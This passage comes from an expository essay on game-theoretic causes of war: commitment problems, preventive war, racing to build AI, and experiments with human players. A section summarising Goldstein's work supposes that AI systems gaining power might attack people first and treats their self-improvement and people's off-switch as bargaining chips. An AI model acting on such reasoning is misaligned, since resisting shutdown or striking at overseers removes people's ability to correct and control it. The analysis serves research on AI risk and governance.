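Suppose B can prove its cost of fighting, perhaps by letting A inspect its forces. A and B will then reach a deal whether B is tough or vulnerable. A tough B can show that its cost is 5, and A will demand no more than 65. If B stays silent, A can infer that B is vulnerable and demand 85, which B will accept.

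The same reasoning works when B's possible losses from a fight vary widely. If A assumes that a silent B would suffer average losses, any B with lower losses does better to prove it. This raises the average among those that stay silent, so more of them have a reason to disclose their losses. This continues until only the most vulnerable B has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling.

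A tough B gets 35 whether it fights or concedes 65, so A may have to offer it slightly more than 35 to give it a reason to disclose its strength. A still gains, because demanding 63 from a B that proves it is tough and 85 from any other raises A's expected payoff from 67.5 to 74.

Unravelling can fail for several reasons. B might be unable to prove its costs, or A might not know whether B could, in which case A learns little from B's silence. The proof might also weaken B. If B's strength depends on a secret weapon, showing the weapon to A may help A defend against it.

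Clifton describes a possible way for B to reveal its secret weapon safely. Before B reveals anything, A commits to a deal and promises not to use what it learns. They could then decide the outcome by a lottery with the same odds as a fight. Two programs could also make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what is needed for a bargain. According to Clifton, agents that can disclose and commit in this way always have an equilibrium without waste. But B must be able to rely on A's promise, so this replaces a problem of information with one of commitment.

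### Would very capable agents always settle?

Clifton lists six ways in which agents that each maximise their expected utility can still end up in a costly conflict.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent can't or won't disclose private information | A demands 85 because it doesn't know B's cost of fighting |
| Agents can't commit to a deal | Both guard the junction because neither can bind itself to leave it open |
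| A prize is indivisible and nobody can draw lots | Two princes claim the same throne |
| Agents settle on a bad equilibrium | Two players keep meeting at B, though both would rather meet at A |
| Agents misjudge each other's choices | Two drivers enter a one-lane bridge, each expecting the other to wait |
| An agent fears that its rival punishes cooperation | It refuses every deal in case the rival attacks agents that accept one |

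Clifton argues informally that the list is complete. If agents know everything relevant about each other, can make their commitments depend on each other's, and can draw lots, then any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each agent more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. So if a game has only wasteful equilibria, one of the first three causes must be present. The other three cover cases in which a good equilibrium exists but the agents don't reach it. Clifton considers the last of these implausible.

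The list treats each agent as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside wars that benefit the leaders who order them but harm soldiers and citizens, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice. An AI system or a company whose parts have different interests might have the same problem.

Some people who write about AI expect sufficiently rational agents to always settle, because a fight would waste something they could have shared. If two such agents disagreed about who would win, they could simulate the war, or fight over 1% of the territory and accept the result for the rest. They could also jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, while each checks that the other doesn't cheat.

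These proposals would work only if each agent could verify what the other showed it and rely on the other to accept the result. A rival could, for example, present fake source code or hold back some of its forces. If "sufficiently rational" includes being able to prove anything and keep any promise, the claim is nearly true by definition for hidden strength, and we can infer little from it about agents that are extremely capable in other ways but can't do these things.

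Clifton gives three reasons why such agents might exist. The first AGIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design successors that others can trust. Even if they could design such successors, doing so might take so long that an agent would fall behind its rivals. And some civilisations might be so complex that others could only find out how willing they are to fight by running simulations that take enormous resources. The first two problems might be temporary, but a war in the meantime could still do permanent damage.

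Even with perfect disclosure and commitment, agents could bind themselves to incompatible demands before they know what the others have demanded. Partial improvements could make things worse, because an agent whose threats have become more believable may make more of them, and it will have to carry some out when a rival refuses to give in.

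## Positions that make their holder stronger later

Positions with high POWER are valuable for what they let the holder do next, which may include taking more. This often makes them harder to divide than something like a harvest, which gives neither farmer an advantage in next year's dispute. If two sides divide a mountain range with only one pass, for example, whoever holds the pass can use it to attack the rest. The other side may therefore refuse a division that it would accept if it expected the division to last.

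This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit everyone but at least one side would later have reason to break it. It can cause a war even when neither side hides anything. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that hidden strength is a poor explanation for some wars. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war over hidden strength should end fairly soon. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. In the usual models of hidden strength, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always prefers conceding it to fighting. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

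### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a declining side attacks so that it won't have to bargain from a weaker position later. Suppose A and B share a source of income that yields 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this income is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the winner takes all of it permanently, and fighting costs each side 1. A would win with probability 0.6 now, but B is growing stronger, and from the next period on, A's chance will be 0.2.

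If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, B can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a fight next period. B won't settle for less than that, which leaves A at most 3. Even if B hands over all of the current period's income, waiting is worth no more to A than:

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

So A attacks. B expects only 3 from the war, and together they expect 8 of the 10 they could have shared. Splitting the income 60–40 forever would give A 6 and B 4, but A knows that B would break the deal next period, when it could get 7 by fighting. B would gain if it could bind itself to a deal, since it could then give A 5 to prevent the attack and keep 5.

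B could also prevent the war by paying A an extra 1.3 in advance, but it doesn't have the money yet. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that such wars depend on this kind of limit, and that borrowing could remove it. To borrow, B would need a lender who trusts it to repay once it is strong.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

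Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. Let M_A and M_B be what each side can secure by fighting, and let B be the side that is growing. They fight if:

δ × M_B(next period) − M_B(now) > total value − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

Here δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side measures how much the rising side's strength grows in one period, and the right-hand side is what a fight would waste. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the right-hand side is 10 − 8 = 2.

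The condition is simpler for very patient agents. Suppose that a war destroys a fraction d of all future income and that the rising side's chance of winning will increase once, by Δ. The declining side attacks if Δ × (1 − d) > d. If a war destroys a tenth of the income, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. The shift has to exceed 25 points if a war destroys a fifth, and no shift is large enough if it destroys half.

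The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but by 0.1 in each of four periods. B can now give A the whole income for four periods before A's chance reaches 0.2. Waiting is then worth up to 5.4 to A, so A doesn't attack.

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. If A's chance falls in two steps of 0.2, neither step meets the condition. A still attacks, because waiting would be worth only 4.3 even if B were generous for two periods.

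Powell shows that an advantage to striking first works in the same way. Suppose two agents are evenly matched, but whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total from attacking first, so no division satisfies both. An agent that keeps negotiating risks being attacked first, which would cut its chance of winning from 70% to 30% in a single move. If war destroyed 30% instead, each would expect only 49% from attacking first, and an even split would satisfy both.

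He also treats indivisible prizes and risk-seeking agents as commitment problems, because in both cases the agents could avoid a war by drawing lots if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

The shift in power can also happen within one side. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would destroy 20. The first state as a whole should accept any settlement above 48, and the second should concede up to 68. But the first state's ruling faction keeps everything the state gets if it stays in office and gets nothing if it loses office. It has a 50% chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. War is therefore worth about 43 to the faction (0.6 × 80 × 0.9), so it wants a settlement of at least 86, which the second state would never offer. The opposition could prevent the war by promising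 the rulers a generous share after they lose office, but the rulers have no reason to believe the promise.

### Dividing the source of strength

In the example of A and B, B grows stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargain. Fearon's 1996 model, which Powell restates, covers cases where the disputed thing is itself a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In each period of the model, B demands some of A's territory, and A must accept or fight. The more territory B holds, the more likely it is to win a fight.

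Fearon proved that the two sides never fight as long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength. This holds even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, which might seem to make fighting at once A's best choice.

To see why, suppose each side starts with half the territory and B's chance of winning always equals its share. The whole territory again yields 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and fighting costs each side 1. A expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If it gives up 1% of the territory, it gets 0.49 this period and can still expect 3.9 from a fight next period:

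0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4

A therefore loses nothing by delaying the fight. The same is true in each later period, so B can keep taking another 1%. After 40 periods B holds 90%, a war is worth nothing to A, and B takes the rest. A loses everything, even though fighting would never have been the better choice.

A sudden gain in strength changes this. Suppose B holds half the territory but would win a war with probability 0.7. B expects 6 from fighting and 5 from keeping what it has, so it will attack unless A gives it more. But the next strip of land is a ridge that would raise B's chance of winning to 0.9. A expects 2 from fighting now. If A gives up the ridge, it gets at most 0.5 this period and expects nothing from a later war, so it fights. If the land had been flat, a small concession would have left A with about 2.3, which is more than it expects from fighting.

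They could avoid this war if A paid B in something that doesn't make B stronger. A could keep the ridge and give B slightly more than a tenth of the total income each period. B would then get a little over 6 and A nearly 4. This deal could last because B's chance of winning a war stays at 0.7, so A keeps having a reason to pay. Two agents that want the same powerful position may therefore do better to share what it produces than to divide control of it. Sharing helps only if the position produces something they can separate from control, which is harder when they want control itself.

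Ridges and rivers are common, so it matters how large a jump must be to cause a war. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause one if the states are patient enough. Powell attributes part of this result to the fixed cost of fighting, which becomes trivial to patient states compared with an endless stream of income. If a war instead destroys a fraction d of the income, the size required depends on which side makes the offers. When the side giving up territory makes them, it keeps everything saved by avoiding war, and it fights only over a jump larger than d/(1 − d), which is 25 points if a war destroys a fifth of the income. When the side demanding territory makes the offers, even a small jump can cause a war.

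### When a long future makes fighting worthwhile

Patience made war more likely in the first example too. With a discount factor of 0.5, the flow of income is worth only 2. A then expects 0.2 from fighting and up to 1.7 from waiting, so it doesn't attack.

Agents that care about the future can also have a reason to fight when nobody's strength is changing. A state may be able to deter its rival only by paying for an army forever. Suppose two very patient states spend 30% of their joint income on arms, which leaves 70% to enjoy. A war would permanently destroy 20% of that income, but the winner would have the other 80% and no rival to arm against. The two states together expect more from war than from peace, so at least one of them prefers to attack. Powell notes that in 1953 President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so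 indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

McBride and Skaperdas worked out how this depends on the length of the future. In the version they used for an experiment, two identical agents compete for 100 in every period, and each must spend 30 on arms to keep its place. If they settle, they split the 100 and each nets 20. If either chooses to fight, the fight destroys 30 of that period's prize and eliminates one of them at random. The winner collects 100 in every later period without having to arm.

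A fight costs the pair 30 once and saves them 60 in every later period. If there is always a probability p of another period, they can expect p/(1 − p) more of them, so fighting pays when:

p/(1 − p) × 60 > 30

This is true when p is above 1/3. In general, the threshold is D/(D + E), where D is what a fight destroys and E is what both sides spend on arms each period. The threshold falls when a fight destroys less or when the two sides spend more on arms.

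Repeated dealings are known to support cooperation when a victim can retaliate later, but here the loser is gone. The result also assumes that the agents can't agree to disarm. If they could, each would net 50 per period and have much less to gain from eliminating the other. McBride and Skaperdas argue that complete disarmament has been very rare in history, so the realistic alternative to war is usually an armed peace.

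The single-agent theorems apply most clearly to far-sighted agents, and in the grid worlds, trapping H in a corridor became attractive to A only when A was far-sighted. The agents that care most about keeping their options open may therefore also gain the most from permanently getting rid of a rival.

### Tests with people

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites the political scientist Graham Allison's count that 12 of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. But those cases differ in many other ways, and we can rarely isolate a single cause of a historical war. Several researchers have therefore paid people to play simplified versions of the models.

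McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two students in each pair chose "split" or "flip" once, at the start of a match, and they fought if either chose "flip". The researchers varied the chance that the match would continue for another round.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
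|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future clearly led to more fighting. But nearly half of the pairs fought even when there was only one round, when nobody should have. Peace required both players to choose it, so a minority who chose to fight could cause many of these fights. The experiment shows that many people notice when eliminating a rival would benefit them. It doesn't show whether they would find a way to make peace cheaper, because the researchers fixed the cost of arms at 30 and gave players no way to disarm.

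In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested preventive war, again varying the chance of another round. One player proposed how to divide a prize of 1, and the other could accept or fight, which led to a lottery for that prize and all later ones. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% to 70% after the first round, and each player lost 0.2 if they fought. When the chance of another round was 0.3, an offer of 0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight in the first round. When it was 0.7, the other player would have needed about 1.57, more than the whole prize.

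Once players had some experience of the game, they rejected 51% of first offers when the future was short and 63% when it was long. With 36 people in each group, this difference could easily be partly due to chance, although it was clearer among offers of at least half the prize (45% when the future was short, 61% when it was long). Proposers facing a short future offered only 0.63 on average, so the other players had good reason to reject many of them.

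Abbink and colleagues instead varied the size of the shift in power. Students in Nanjing played a two-stage game in which the rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens in each stage. If the declining player fought in the first stage, it gave up 5 tokens for an 80% chance of winning all 20, so it could expect to net 11 on average. The rising player could offer no more than 10 in that stage, and its promises about the second stage weren't binding. Declining players started a preventive war in 56.6% of games.

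In another version, the declining player's chance in the first stage was 70%. It could then expect only 9 from fighting, so an offer of 10 should have satisfied it. The rate of preventive war fell to 41.0%. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the rate was 46.8% with the larger shift and 25.1% with the smaller one.

The declining players were right to distrust their rivals, because in games that reached the second stage, rising players offered less than one token out of ten on average. Declining players ignored what rising players announced about their later offers.

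When Abbink and colleagues let the rising player bind itself to a second-stage offer, the rate of preventive war fell from 56.6% to 44.3%. In theory it should have fallen to zero. It stayed higher partly because in 42% of games the rising player promised fewer than 11 tokens in total, less than the declining player could expect from fighting. Binding promises helped mainly when they were large enough. Declining players then fought 32% of the time, compared with 60% when the promise was too small.

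Players also fought fewer wars when they talked before the game or played repeatedly with the same partner, even though they still couldn't make binding promises. When fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, preventive wars almost disappeared as long as the first offer was generous.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested commitment problems and private information about strength in the same set of laboratory experiments. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while adding private information made no significant difference. But Quek tested private information in games where power was already shifting, so the players had a strong reason to fight whether or not anyone was hiding something. The experiments therefore don't show whether private information causes conflict when power is stable. Quek also found that the commitment problem influenced Japan's decisions on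 the eve of the Pacific War.

The effects in all of these experiments go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are much smaller. Changes that should have raised the rate of fighting from 0 to 100 percent usually raised it by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some people fought when they couldn't expect to gain from it, perhaps because they thought an offer was unfair, and others accepted a guaranteed payment rather than gamble on a slightly better one. Agents that calculate their expected payoffs more exactly might follow the theory more closely, both when it predicts peace and when it predicts fighting.

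### People and AI systems

Goldstein applies this theory to people and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly equal power. The AI systems are gaining power, and people can't rely on them to keep today's bargain once they are stronger. People might therefore attack early, or the AI systems might expect this and attack first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the balance to shift. AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly in larger models. And AI systems that help improve AI could accelerate progress.

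The first of these three is the least alarming, because gradual growth gives the rising side time to compensate the declining one. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 model in arguing that sudden gains may be among the most dangerous, and lists historical cases such as the army reforms and railway building that Russia was due to complete by 1917. But Goldstein also argues that test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, so it is hard to say how often sudden new abilities would shift power enough to matter.

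Some bargains between people and AI would shift power. Goldstein's examples are whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people can switch them off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it shifts power a little. In Fearon's model, however, small concessions that bring small gains in strength don't lead to war. But people could keep making concessions that each look harmless until they had nothing left to bargain with. An off-switch is more like the ridge, since it either works or doesn't, and giving it up could change the balance of power all at once.

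Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI. He also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, and including them in democratic institutions. In Powell's condition, slower growth makes the shift in power smaller, and trade increases what a war would waste. But a limit on growth has to hold for every developer, and if people expect it to fail, they could have a reason to attack while they still can.

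Goldstein also describes a second problem, which is how destructive a war becomes once it has started. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that wages total war against a restrained rival gets 0.3, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but neither side gains by breaking a limit the other respects, so the difficulty is agreeing on the limit. Human enemies have used conspicuous lines as limits, such as coastlines or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, and both sides usually have cities and civilians to protect. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests that giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, could create a line that both sides recognise.

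The shift in power can also be between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states that are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If one state is about to succeed, its rivals can expect to be much weaker afterwards, and the leading state has no obvious way to guarantee that it won't use its advantage against them. The essay argues that this creates a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

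## Racing to reach the position first

When nobody holds a position yet and whoever arrives first can keep it, agents compete mainly by trying to arrive early. To do so, an agent usually has to pay more for work that would have become cheaper later, or skip checks that would have made its arrival safer.

### Moving just before a rival

Suppose an empty position is worth 100 to each of two agents. Reaching it in year 5 costs 100, and the cost falls by 10 a year until year 10, when it settles at 50. An agent with no rival would wait until year 10 and net 50. But if one of two rivals plans to arrive in year 10, the other can arrive just before it and net almost 50 instead of nothing. The first agent then gains by arriving earlier still, and so on. This process, called pre-emption, stops only in year 5, when the first to arrive nets nothing and the race has used up the 50 that an agent with no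 rival would have netted.

The agents lose less by racing if second place is worth something. If the second agent to arrive nets 20, the race stops in year 7, when the first also nets 20. Together they net 40, compared with 70 if they had waited until year 10.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of pre-emption makes two firms earn the same, though this doesn't hold in general with more firms. They also found that both firms can wait and adopt the technology late if the gain from going first is small enough. For this to happen, each firm must earn at least as much from adopting together late as from going first at any earlier date (Steg, 2016, *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*). An early mover has the technology to itself only until its rival follows, so waiting is easier to sustain when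 the rival would follow soon.

A race can also end almost as soon as it starts. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start can deter its rivals from competing at all. The race continues if a firm that is behind has a real chance of leapfrogging the leader.

### Racing to the precipice

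Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which going faster endangers everyone. In their model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and three other quantities matter:

- **Capability (c)** is a random number between 0 and μ for each team. A larger μ means that skill matters more, compared with skipping precautions.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
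- **Enmity (e)** is how much each team minds another team winning, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. So a team doesn't care whose AI works when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

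Suppose that two teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, even their own. In equilibrium both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, this has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, se, that much more often.
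- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. This costs the team ε/2.

The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/2, which gives:

s = μ/(2e)

With two teams, if μ/(2e) is above 1, both choose total safety. With n teams, each wins 1/n of the time, and the same reasoning gives s = μ/(ne).

If each of two teams knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To catch up with a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if its expected payoff from letting the leader win, s(1 − e), is at least its expected payoff from winning, s − Δ. The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/e, again capped at 1, without being overtaken.

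These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win against four others.

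Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race was safest when teams knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Such teams have no particular reason to fear losing. Once teams learn these capabilities, a weak team has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader with a close rival.

The highest figures in the table depend on the assumption that a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few governments would say this openly, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond if a rival slows down.

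### Does the fear of a shared disaster slow a race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, less than 1/2, of succeeding first.

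A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, careful development by both is an equilibrium, but so is acceleration by both, because the model assumes that one accelerating country creates the whole danger, and a country can't reduce it by being careful while its rival accelerates.

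Returns before AGI arrives can also encourage careful development. Suppose c is 10 and each round has a 90% chance that nobody reaches AGI. Careful development by both countries becomes an equilibrium if, before AGI arrives, it earns each country at least about 0.67 more per round than accelerating would. The countries can also agree to be careful until one of them accelerates, but only if each can detect what the other is doing.

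In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), by contrast, even the risk of an enormous disaster doesn't deter a race. Each side compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival do so. The AGI is safe with probability π; otherwise both sides lose D, whoever deployed it. D therefore lowers the value of both options equally and cancels out of the comparison.

For example, suppose π is 0.8, deployment costs 10 and second place is worth nothing. Going first is better than going second if the AGI is worth more than 12.5. But if D is 100, the first to deploy expects a net gain only if the AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between these values, an agent deploys at an expected loss to prevent its rival from going first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as D increases.

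This cancellation depends on the rival deploying. If the AGI is worth 20, going first is worth −14, going second is worth −20, and each side gets 0 if nobody deploys. An agent that expects its rival to hold back should therefore do the same. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider whether the race needs to start. Holding back is hard to sustain if both sides expect the AGI's value to rise above 37.5. Each then knows that the other will eventually want to deploy, so each has a reason to deploy slightly earlier, as in the example of the empty position.

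The prospect of a worse disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose an agent believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 if D is 100. That covers the cost of deployment, so the agent would rather go first even if the AGI were almost worthless.

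*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which starts ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. If they consider losing control of AI bad enough, a pause by both can be stable, and if they consider it worse still, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races because this is its only chance to overtake.

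### When rivals can see each other slow down

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if its rival made no further progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

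Both firms may keep going until disaster if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. In a version with both problems, low trust always leads to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster can both be equilibria. Faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

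In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. Racing is an equilibrium when this risk is low, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium when it is high, and both are equilibria at intermediate levels. If firms can hide their newest systems for a while, keeping pace is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

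Transparency therefore helps in some models and hurts in others, partly because the agents learn different things. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and respond by taking risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down, so they can make their own restraint depend on the rival's.

Seeing what rivals have already spent can also increase waste. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2016) studies agents that each choose their effort once, after seeing how much earlier agents spent in total. Early agents spend more to discourage later ones. Five agents competing for a prize of 100 spend more than 95 in total if they choose one after another, compared with 80 if they choose at the same time.

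*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gives the same game to language models, describes the rules. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race ends at a random time after at least five rounds, and the player in front wins a prize. But each unsafe choice increases a player's chance of losing all their earnings.

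Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The data did not support the prediction that behaviour would differ between risk levels. Unsafe development put only that player's own earnings at risk, so the experiment doesn't show how readily people would endanger everyone else to win.

### Attacking the leader

An agent that expects to lose a race may try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

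This is a case of preventive war, but the weaker side also has to judge when the leader is about to succeed. Suppose a state has 50 now and would keep only 10 if its rival reached superintelligence first. Sabotage would prevent this but would lose the state 10 on average, mainly through retaliation. If the state has only one chance to act, it should sabotage the rival when the rival's chance of success is above 25%, since doing nothing would then lose it more than 10 on average. If the leader knows this, the threat alone may make it hold back.

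*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid attention, and a misreading could start a war. The threat of attack might also fail to deter a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone attacks and could then block the attack.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires that each side can see the other's project well enough and can sabotage it. A leader could upset this balance by hardening its project against sabotage. With better defences in the example, a weaker state that attempted sabotage might lose more than 40 instead of 10, so an attack would never be worthwhile. But the weaker state would then have a reason to attack before the leader finished its defences.

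The weaker state may still decide not to attack. If the leader has nuclear weapons, the expected loss from retaliation could far exceed 40. The weaker state might also doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be decisive. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that these doubts also undermine the case for racing. States have a strong reason to race only if they believe that the first to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and a rival that believes this has a strong reason to stop them. On this view, each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

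*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. In the basic version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation may become possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

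### What slows a race

Sharing the prize reduces the gain from being first. In Tan's example, an agent prefers to go first once the AGI is worth 12.5. If the second agent is guaranteed 40% of the AGI's value, this threshold rises to 62.5, also the point where the two sides' combined expected benefits outweigh their losses. If they share equally, neither gains by going first. Under a proposed windfall clause, the winner agrees in advance to share its profits. But the second agent has to trust a much stronger winner to pay, which is another commitment problem.

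Tan also considers making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. In the model, the deposit has to be twice D to deter every deployment that is harmful overall. No company could pay that much if D is the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a common speed limit on competing AI labs. In the main example, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an existing scenario and adjusts the strength of competition to fit that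 speed, so the model estimates how a rule would change such a race, not how fast labs will actually go.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. It requires safety controls and audits but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every advance in capabilities immediately, since no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some of their research private.

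Verified information about progress can slow a race while the rivals are far from the goal, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. But Tan expects verification to cause a final sprint if it reveals that someone is close, and therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

A state can also reduce the harm it would suffer from losing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making countries more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less dangerous to them. If the weaker state in the sabotage example could keep 40 instead of 10 after losing the race, it would have no reason to give up 10 for sabotage, even if it were certain to lose.

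The leader could achieve something similar by convincing its rivals that it wouldn't use its advantage to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that even a modest increase in rivals' confidence might be enough to prevent a war. But rivals would still have to trust the leader, whereas a state can make itself more resilient without trusting anyone.

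## Commitments to incompatible demands

In several of the conflicts above, the agents fight because one of them can't bind itself to a deal. A rising power can't commit to staying generous, and the winner of a race can't commit to sharing. But an agent that can keep any promise can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. If two agents do this before learning what the other has done, they may be unable to avoid a fight.

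### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare to drive on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use payoffs like these, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
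| **First driver dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

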